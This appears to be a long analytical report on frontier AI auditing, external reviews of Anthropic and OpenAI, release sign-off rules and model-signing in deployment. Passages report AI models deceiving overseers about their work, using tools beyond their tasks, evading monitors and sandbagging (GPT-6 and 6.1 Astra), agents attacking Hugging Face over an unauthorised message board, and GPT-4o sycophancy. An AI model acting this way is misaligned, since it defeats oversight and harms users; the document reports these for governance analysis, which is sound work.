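An internal audit team reports to the board, so customers, insurers and governments learn only what the board passes on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent outside auditors check companies on the public's behalf. It defines such an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep but secure access to non-public information.

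The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security and broader social harms such as addiction. It also covers models that only staff use and how the company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues think that checking each part alone leads to wrong conclusions about the whole. For instance, Heron and its filter might both pass while forty engineers could still access a copy of Heron without the filter.

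Audits differ in how much they establish, so the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditors can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
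| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving them | That no materially significant deception has taken place | Not yet feasible |

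Auditors' evidence might include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much of it they need depends on the level and subject of the audit. Suppose they ask whether Heron is the company's strongest model. At the lowest level, they have to take the company's answer on trust. With records of computing use, they could look for a large training run that nobody mentioned, but a dishonest company could leave that run out of the records. To rule this out, they would need a way to measure computing use without relying on the company, and nobody has yet built one that works well enough at this scale.

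Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to come with a list of its assumptions, and to lapse when one of them fails. A finding that the filter covers every route to Heron would lapse on the day the company added a phone app. This is stricter than dating a report, and much more useful to someone reading it the following year.

Several of the writers work for organisations that assess AI companies or might sell audits to them, so they have some stake in the demand for audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to check what outside reviewers have achieved so far and whether there is evidence that audits change behaviour.

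### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic has set out the conditions for outside review in more detail than most developers do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to obtain an external review of a Risk Report when two conditions are met: the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable outside safety researcher couldn't tell whether to agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each judge that a report meets the second condition. At least 200 employees receive the full text and could object if they thought the public version left out too much.

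In April 2026, the trust also gained the power to request a review whether or not these conditions hold, and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log.

Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with it and similar companies. This rule is sensible but weaker than it looks, because a firm with a tenth of its business elsewhere would satisfy it.

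The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds up, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions in the public version. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

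By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and any plans that follow from it. The review doesn't delay that decision, though it can embarrass them or change the next one. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing reviews before the board and the trust consider the report. It may also divide a report among several reviewers, which makes it easier to find specialists but could leave nobody outside the company with a view of the whole report.

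Under a separate rule, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This is closer to an ordinary audit. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the results, and none appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Anthropic's own review from October 2024 suggests what such a check might find. The company reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The late round is the clearer breach, but it almost certainly matters less, because weak techniques can make a dangerous model look safe. A reviewer who checks only whether the company ran its tests on time would miss that problem. Under the policy, the annual reviewer assesses procedure rather than "substantive outcomes", so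 another reviewer has to judge the quality of the tests.

### What outside reviewers found in 2026

Most of the published reviews came from METR, which now does some work that is closer to auditing than to evaluation. In March it reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic let METR read five passages omitted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

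The next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher. Anthropic's February Risk Report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Anthropic's older tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR examined the survey questions. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40 per cent.

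Five of the employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five, but not to the employees whose answers implied less risk, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, as METR (2026) explained in the original version of its review. METR expected the company to correct this. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and months of public use. Based on the February report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

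METR found the missing answer by comparing a summary with the records behind it. Further testing of Opus 4.6 would not have revealed it. METR still didn't see everything, because Anthropic supplied only summaries of the follow-up conversations. The review took about nine weeks from its official start to publication, roughly twice what the policy allows. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing from the review. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove confidential details but not suppress a review.

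METR had much more access in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

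Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could speed up other developers, is plausible, and METR did list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see how much evidence is missing, but they cannot evaluate it.

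During the same visit, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with the private version METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been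 more informative.

This exposes a weakness in Anthropic's rule. An external review becomes compulsory only once Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold, which it defines partly as a doubling in the pace of progress. A company that estimates slightly less than a doubling therefore isn't obliged to let outsiders check its estimate. The trust could still ask for a review, but thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and thinks it should next time. METR's review covered only the section on automated research, so the sections on biological weapons and misalignment had no comparable published check.

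Reviewers have also examined several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks of internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thanked the four companies for allowing more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. It expected unauthorised AI agents inside companies to become substantially harder to shut down within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the review late in the year.

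Investigating an incident is different work, because investigators start with known damage and trace it back. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days spent at OpenAI's premises after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that one or two agents were responsible. The investigators found that about 700 were, and that about 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Six days is very little time for so much material, but it was enough to change the basic account of the incident. Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage in 2026, and the company extended it.

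### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these reviews depended on a company agreeing to them. The best evidence on how such dependence affects auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, in which the regulator's side of the project assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate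 readings.

Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of the plants that kept the old system exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference can't simply come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

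Pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (about a fifth of the typical spread between readings), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The drop is modest, but it came from changing how the auditors worked, without changing the pollution limits. Because the researchers introduced the new rules together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

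The point about incentives is the easiest to apply to AI. A repeat check deters false reports if the expected penalty for making one exceeds the gain. Suppose a favourable report on Heron would bring its auditor £50,000 in future work, and a second firm rechecks one report in ten. If the recheck always exposes a false report, the penalty has to exceed £500,000. The figure rises to £1 million if the recheck succeeds only half the time. Rechecking more reports is usually easier than collecting fines of that size from a small firm.

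AI companies could also copy much of the payment system. Each could pay into a common fund according to its size, and a body that doesn't sell AI could set the fees and choose the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want the field to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients, and they propose standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Anthropic's trust already has a small part of this role because it approves the reviewers, but the company still selects them.

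Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but very few can examine a frontier developer, and some of those employ people who used to work at one. If four auditors were qualified and two had conflicts of interest, the draw would be between the other two. The fund could still rotate auditors every few years and require a company to give a reason for rejecting one.

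An AI audit is also harder to recheck than a chimney reading. An engineer can measure the same chimney again with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. A reviewer of a Risk Report judges an argument, so two honest reviewers may disagree, and the company may have changed the model before the second one arrives. The parts of an AI audit to recheck first are those that resemble a chimney reading, such as whether the filter's logs cover every route or whether the fingerprint in production matches the approved one. A second auditor could repeat those checks months later on saved copies of the logs.

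An auditor can also depend on a company without being paid by it. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, but it needed Anthropic's permission to enter the building, see the data and publish what it found. A reviewer who expects to need permission again next year has some reason to soften criticism this year. In Gujarat, the plants had to accept an audit and the regulator could act on the result. Paying AI auditors from a common fund would do less good if companies could still turn them away.

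## Deciding on release: who signs, who can refuse and who can overrule

The approver decides whether to release a model, and has to weigh the evaluators' findings against the benefits of release and the drawbacks of waiting. Auditors and outside reviewers mostly comment after the company has decided. Companies differ in who approves releases, whose agreement the approver needs and who can reverse the decision.

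### From the evidence package to a signature

Suppose the candidate is the version of Heron whose filter failed in 12 of 400 attacks. Before anyone discusses whether to release it, someone outside the research team checks that the evidence package is complete. This person confirms that the fingerprint on the test results matches the candidate's and that every criterion agreed in March has either a result or an explanation. An incomplete package goes back, and the meeting is postponed. Without this rule, an approver who notices a missing test a few days before launch may decide without it to keep the launch date.

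The evaluators, or a committee that reviews their work, then send a written recommendation. It should name one course of action and state what evidence would have changed it. Each reviewer should write down their view before the committee meets, and anyone who still disagrees afterwards should attach a dissent, because disagreement can easily go unreported. At OpenAI, for example, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decision that the group needs, so a group that split five to two could send leadership the same recommendation as a unanimous one.

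The approver can approve the release, approve it with conditions, ask for more testing or refuse. More testing makes sense only if the results could change the decision. Conditions suit risks that depend on who uses the model or how many people use it. They are also the easiest compromise in a divided meeting, so they tend to be vague. "Monitor closely" is a poor condition because nobody could show that the production team had broken it. Refusal is right when no condition the company can enforce would reduce the risk enough.

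OpenAI's advisory group has a narrower choice. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions. Only leadership can refuse outright, and the group is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That expectation is reasonable for ordinary releases, but it may discourage reviewers from asking whether a model should be released at all.

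One named person should sign, even after a committee has discussed the release. The signer should describe the accepted risk in events as well as percentages, because writing down an expected number of attacks will probably make them think harder than writing "low residual risk". For example, Heron's filter fails about 3 per cent of the time. If people attempt 1,000 cyberattacks a day, a full release would let through about 30 a day. A release to one per cent of traffic for thirty days would let through about nine in total, or 14 if the failure rate is at its upper bound of 4.8 per cent.

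| Entry | Heron's sign-off record |
|---|---|
| Version | Fingerprint of the model, instructions, filter and list of tools |
| Recommendation | Conditional approval, by five votes to two |
| Dissent | Two reviewers want more tests of attacks spread over several messages |
| Decision | Conditional approval, with the signer's name, the date and a reply to the dissent |
| Risk accepted | About nine successful requests for help with attacks in thirty days, possibly 14 |
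| Conditions | One per cent of traffic; filter on every route; the head of production checks both daily |
| Approval lapses | After thirty days, after any change to the fingerprint, or when somebody publishes a way round the filter |

The last entry matters because an approval rests on facts that can change. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework similarly requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. The company also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due in less than a month.

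The exception for a coming release depends on a plan that may fail. In September 2026 OpenAI was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it then cancelled the release. If a review of an older model had been due in September, the exception could have excused the company from updating a report even though the successor was never released. An approval that simply expires doesn't depend on release plans.

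### Advice, veto and override

An adviser can try to persuade the approver but can't stop a release. A company can strengthen advice by making the approver wait for it, answer it in writing or publish it, but the approver can still reject the advice.

A veto lets its holder block a release. The release may need the holder's explicit approval, or it may go ahead unless the holder objects within a set time. Under the second, weaker form, a reviewer who is on holiday or never hears about the release has in effect approved it.

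An override lets a more senior person or body proceed against a reviewer's recommendation or veto. If the chief executive can override a veto, it is little more than strong advice, although the chief executive has to go against it openly. Boards can often also reverse a decision after management has made it. That can work for a model on the company's own servers, but it is nearly useless once the company has published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

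### Who decides at each company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, so a member who often objects may not be reappointed. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review leadership's decisions, which the board can reverse. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees the risks.

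The framework doesn't exclude anyone from acting as the chief executive's designate, so an executive who runs research could fill the role. OpenAI could fix this by barring anyone who manages the team that built the model. Staff can sometimes notice an override because they can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may limit access to very sensitive information. Outsiders are less able to notice one because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but doesn't promise to disclose that leadership overruled the group.

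OpenAI's leadership used to have less discretion because the company followed a fixed rule. In February 2025, it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards, and could keep developing only those that scored "high" or lower (OpenAI, 2025). The framework it adopted that April requires a judgment about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This standard is more flexible, but it makes the choice of decision-maker more important. The rights to approve, refuse and overrule may change again in the version that OpenAI was preparing in August 2026.

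Anthropic requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each Risk Report. Together they decide whether its assessment is adequate and which development or deployment plans follow. If both must agree, each has a veto, but the policy doesn't explain what happens when they disagree or who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer at will, the officer's veto is a weak check. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if an argument about the risks from competitors' models plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

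An evaluator at Anthropic who thinks the signers broke the policy can report this anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. The board hears about such reports every quarter, and promptly if the company substantiates one that involves a material safety risk. Evaluators can therefore bypass a signer who ignores them, though the process may be too slow to stop a release that is only days away.

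Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon described their arrangements more briefly in frameworks published in 2025. At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can become generally available only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. Microsoft's staff submit a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. The recommendation must argue that the safeguards work and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

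When a model crosses a threshold, Amazon's evaluators report it to the company's lawyers, its chief security officer and the senior vice-president whose team developed the model. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. The vice-president needs the report but also has the most to gain from softening it, so it helps that the others receive it too.

In all five companies, senior executives or an internal body normally make the release decision. A reviewer's influence depends heavily on how they respond to an unwelcome finding.

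### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. Its replies flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that its automated tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it before release. The company released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

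The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because people often like flattery. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 15 per cent of sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 10 to about 31 per cent. If user tests look good for 80 per cent of faulty updates and 90 per cent of sound ones, and the two kinds of evidence are otherwise independent, a good user test lowers that probability only to about 28 per cent. At that level of risk, spending a week investigating what bothered the testers would be worthwhile.

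OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block the launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user tests looked good. It would give more weight to spot checks by people, improve its automated tests and user experiments, and check more carefully whether models followed its published principles for their behaviour. It also planned an optional early phase in which some users could try a version and comment on it. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, so it promised to say more about such updates and their known limitations.

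The promise to block launches over a model's behaviour is the most useful of these. Before, the company could let favourable data outweigh the testers' advice. Under the new rule, the same advice could be enough to stop a release if the approver was willing to act on it.

### GPT-6 Astra and its cancelled successor

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception, which was on its list of blocking faults. Earlier that month, the company had approved the model's predecessor with unusually heavy conditions.

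That earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set hidden traps in very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

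The approval came with conditions. Only a small group of testers would receive the most advanced cyber functions at first, and other defenders would get them later. OpenAI also added monitors that could stop a task if the model seemed to be acting without permission. It warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, included evidence against releasing Astra. Compared with Sol, Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that these results came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring and that Astra was otherwise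 less likely than Sol to break restrictions.

That was a defensible judgement, and publishing the unfavourable results allowed outsiders to disagree with it. But monitoring was one of the safeguards for the release, and the company already knew that the model could sometimes evade it. The approval therefore relied heavily on Astra behaving well, whatever its motives. That reasoning would have been weaker for a successor that was less honest about its actions.

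GPT-6.1 Astra turned out to be such a successor. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The evaluations measured whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

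Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of both problems. The model reportedly hid the truth about what it had or hadn't done, and used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help. That would have made both problems more dangerous, because a person who leaves an agent alone for a day depends on its report of what it did.

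By refusing, OpenAI gave up the chance to announce the model at its developer conference the next day and its plan to release it within weeks. But the company was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so the case is weaker evidence of what it would do under less scrutiny. These accounts also don't show who refused. Jain explained the reasons in public, but the advisory group may have recommended against the release, or the chief executive may have decided before the group had to.

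Comparing a model with its predecessor gives the approver a simple standard, because nobody has to agree on how much deception is acceptable. The comparison works badly if the predecessor was already poor or if the company tolerates small declines. If ten successive models each deceive their users 5 per cent more often than the one before, the tenth deceives them about 63 per cent more often than the model that preceded the first. A company should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed earlier model.

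OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes how an outside finding changed the model before release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. An early variant, tested with the separate safety filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the variant without those filters refused every request in the test. Variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection.

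SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That left little time to act on a bad result, but the sequence was right because the outside evaluators tested the repaired version before the launch.

### Microsoft's test in India

Reviewers can't refuse a release that they don't know about. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022 Microsoft ran tests in India of a version of its Bing search engine that some OpenAI staff believed contained GPT-4, which neither company had yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft ran the tests without the board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely.

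Microsoft at first disputed this, and a spokesman said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. The company later reportedly acknowledged that some users had received results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but the reported correction supports its central claim. The correction doesn't establish whether the board could have stopped the wider launch or chose not to.

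The dispute is partly about what counts as a release. A product team may see a trial in one country as a way to collect evidence for a later decision. But people in India were already using the model through Bing, and a trial can harm users just as a launch can. The safest rule is to require a sign-off before anyone outside the company can use a model, however few people are involved and whatever the company calls the exercise. Production can enforce this rule by refusing to serve any version without a sign-off record.

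When two companies share a board, each may assume that the other has asked for approval, so whoever controls the servers should be required to ask. The board should also receive a list of every model that either company is serving to outsiders, so that it doesn't first learn of a model from complaints.

### Whether leadership should be able to overrule the reviewers

In its index of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asks OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. One reason to do so is that the chief executive gains more from a launch than almost anyone else, and appoints the people who are supposed to challenge it. If leadership can ignore those people with few consequences, they may start recommending whatever leadership would have decided anyway. The Columbia board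 had a similar concern when it recommended that only an independent technical authority should grant waivers.

Others hold that the executive who answers for the consequences must make the decision. Campos and colleagues' risk owner follows this logic, because a senior manager can hardly be personally responsible for a risk that somebody else accepted or refused. Reviewers also get the blame if a model causes harm but usually not if a useful medical tool arrives six months late, so a committee with a veto may refuse too often. Some releases also reduce risk. If a new version of Heron repairs a serious fault, a committee that can't agree before the weekend leaves users with the faulty one.

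Giving evaluators a veto can also change what they report. An evaluator without a veto can report that the filter fails 3 per cent of the time and leave others to decide whether to launch. If that finding automatically stops the launch, colleagues will press the evaluator to change it before anyone else reads it. Removing the veto doesn't end all of this pressure, as Boeing's authorised representatives found, but it gives people less reason to focus on changing a single test result.

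The company can resolve part of the disagreement by separating questions of fact from questions of judgement. Whether Heron's filter met the criterion agreed in March is a question of fact, and the evaluators should have the last word on it. The chief executive shouldn't be able to record a failed test as a pass. Whether to release Heron despite the failure is a judgement about benefits and harm, and the argument for letting an accountable executive decide is stronger there. But an executive who approves the release should have to record it openly as an exception, give a reason and sign it.

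For the most serious risks, a temporary veto seems better than an absolute veto or mere advice. The reviewers could hold a release for 14 days, during which only the board could let it proceed. After that, the chief executive could override them in writing, and the board would receive both the objection and the reply. Two such holds a year would delay releases by at most 28 days in total. An emergency repair could go out at once if it only tightened the safeguards.

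The temporary veto wouldn't help if the board always supports the chief executive. The company should at least publish how many times leadership overruled the reviewers, and check a year later whether the harm the reviewers feared had occurred. If a company reports no overrides, its reviewers may have persuaded leadership every time, or they may have stopped objecting. The written dissents should help an auditor tell which.

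### When competitors relax their safeguards

An approver may argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger because a competitor has already released a similar one. A clause published in April 2025 lets OpenAI lower its safeguards on this ground, and it drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2025) reported the objections and asked Max Tegmark, FLI's president, for his view.

The argument has some force. If anyone can already get detailed help with cyberattacks from another company's model, Heron's refusals protect fewer people and may drive legitimate security staff to the competitor. But the argument fails if Heron is more capable or reaches many more users. It is also weak when several companies rely on it. If five companies each raise the total risk by 4 per cent, and each considers its own increase too small to matter, the risk rises by about 22 per cent.

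OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor slows the decline in safeguards but sets no minimum. Suppose Heron's developer makes the same promise, and Heron's filter blocks 97 per cent of attacks while a competitor's blocks 70 per cent. The developer could let its rate drop to 75 per cent and still be more protective. If the competitor then fell to 50 per cent, the developer could go down to 55. Only the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would prevent this, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards assesses whether that condition is met.

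Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't formally invoke the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models and any public evidence about how those companies protect them. OpenAI must make a public acknowledgement when it formally adjusts its requirements, but the group might accept weaker safeguards without triggering that duty if it concluded that a release added little to the existing danger. The sign-off record should therefore state whether the decision would have been the same if no competitor had released a comparable model.

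If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on comparisons with other developers to justify a decision, its Risk Report must explain what it knows about those developers' models and safeguards, how this affected the decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. The report must also describe Anthropic's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

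This rightly puts the decision to accept higher risk under competitive pressure before people outside day-to-day management. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison plays a "major" role. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could probably avoid the extra approvals by describing the comparison as one consideration among many. A stricter rule would require those approvals whenever the report uses the comparison at all.

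Under its policy, Anthropic may also have to raise its standards in response to competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay development and deployment until it can. If only one competitor introduces a much better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

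Anthropic's promise to delay is the stronger of these, but it requires evidence about every company, so one secretive competitor could prevent it from ever applying. OpenAI's clause has a related problem because it requires rigorous confirmation that a competitor's safeguards are weaker. An approver can test a competitor's public product but can't see its monitoring or internal controls. Comparable outside tests of every major developer would give approvers better evidence and make it harder to exaggerate a competitor's weaknesses.

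## Moving an approved model into production

Once the approver has signed, somebody still has to load Heron onto the servers that the public uses. An engineer who does this by hand from a folder of similar-looking copies could pick the wrong one by mistake, or decide that another is better than the approved one, and users may then get a version that nobody tested. A company can prevent both by making its deployment software refuse to load any copy that hasn't been approved.

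### Enforcing a sign-off in software

The check starts from a model registry, a central catalogue of a company's models. MLflow, a widely used registry, numbers every version of a model and links it to the training run that produced it. Staff can tag a version, for instance as approved, and can give it an alias, a name they can later move to another version. If the production servers always load the version of Heron with the alias "champion", moving that alias from version 6 to version 7 changes the model that the public uses.

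Aliases make release and rollback quick, but anyone who can move an alias can release a model. MLflow offers role-based permissions only on managed services, such as Databricks. Without those permissions, a hurried researcher could add the approval tag themselves.

Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* describes a job that starts whenever somebody registers a new version of a model. The job evaluates the version, then stops because the version doesn't yet have an approval tag. An approver looks at the results and clicks a button, which adds the tag and lets the deployment continue. A company can require separate approvals from its legal and security teams, restrict each team to setting its own tag, and bar the model's owner from approving. Databricks still labels the approval feature experimental.

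The same documentation warns that the sequence runs with the model owner's credentials, so someone permitted only to register versions could run their own code with the owner's permissions. Databricks recommends using a separate account with minimal permissions. If a company ignored this advice, researchers might be able to bypass the approval step.

AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that code can also approve a model version in Amazon's registry when a test score is good enough. With AWS's project templates, changing the version's status to "Approved" starts its deployment. Automatic approval is convenient for a model that sorts support tickets, but Heron's approval should be decided by a named person, so only that person's account should be able to set the status.

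The approval also has to apply to particular files, because somebody could replace the files behind a version number. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to guard against this. Software lists the model's files with a fingerprint for each, and one digital signature covers the whole list. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if any listed file changes. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, considers signing especially important because the team that trains a large model usually doesn't deploy it.

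A signature shows who vouched for which files, but not whether the files are safe. It covers only what is on the signed list, so the list has to include everything that the evaluators' fingerprint covered.

The deployment system then has to reject anything without a valid signature. Google Cloud offers such a check for container images, which package a program with what it needs to run. The system verifies the signature on an image's fingerprint before deployment, and if the check fails, it blocks the image and logs the reason. It can also recheck images that are already running. A company can keep the servers and the approvals in separate projects, so the people who run one don't control the other.

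Auditors should check the settings as well as the log. In "dry run" mode, the system records a violation but deploys the image anyway, and it always lets through images on an exemption list. A valid image may download Heron's weights from somewhere else when it starts. The image's fingerprint doesn't cover those weights, so the server has to check them separately.

For a model like Heron, the system should require two signatures, so that a thief who steals one key can't release anything. The approver signs the decision, and the lead evaluator signs to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the version in the test results. The evaluator should check this specific fact rather than give a second opinion on the whole release, because people readily sign what their boss has already signed.

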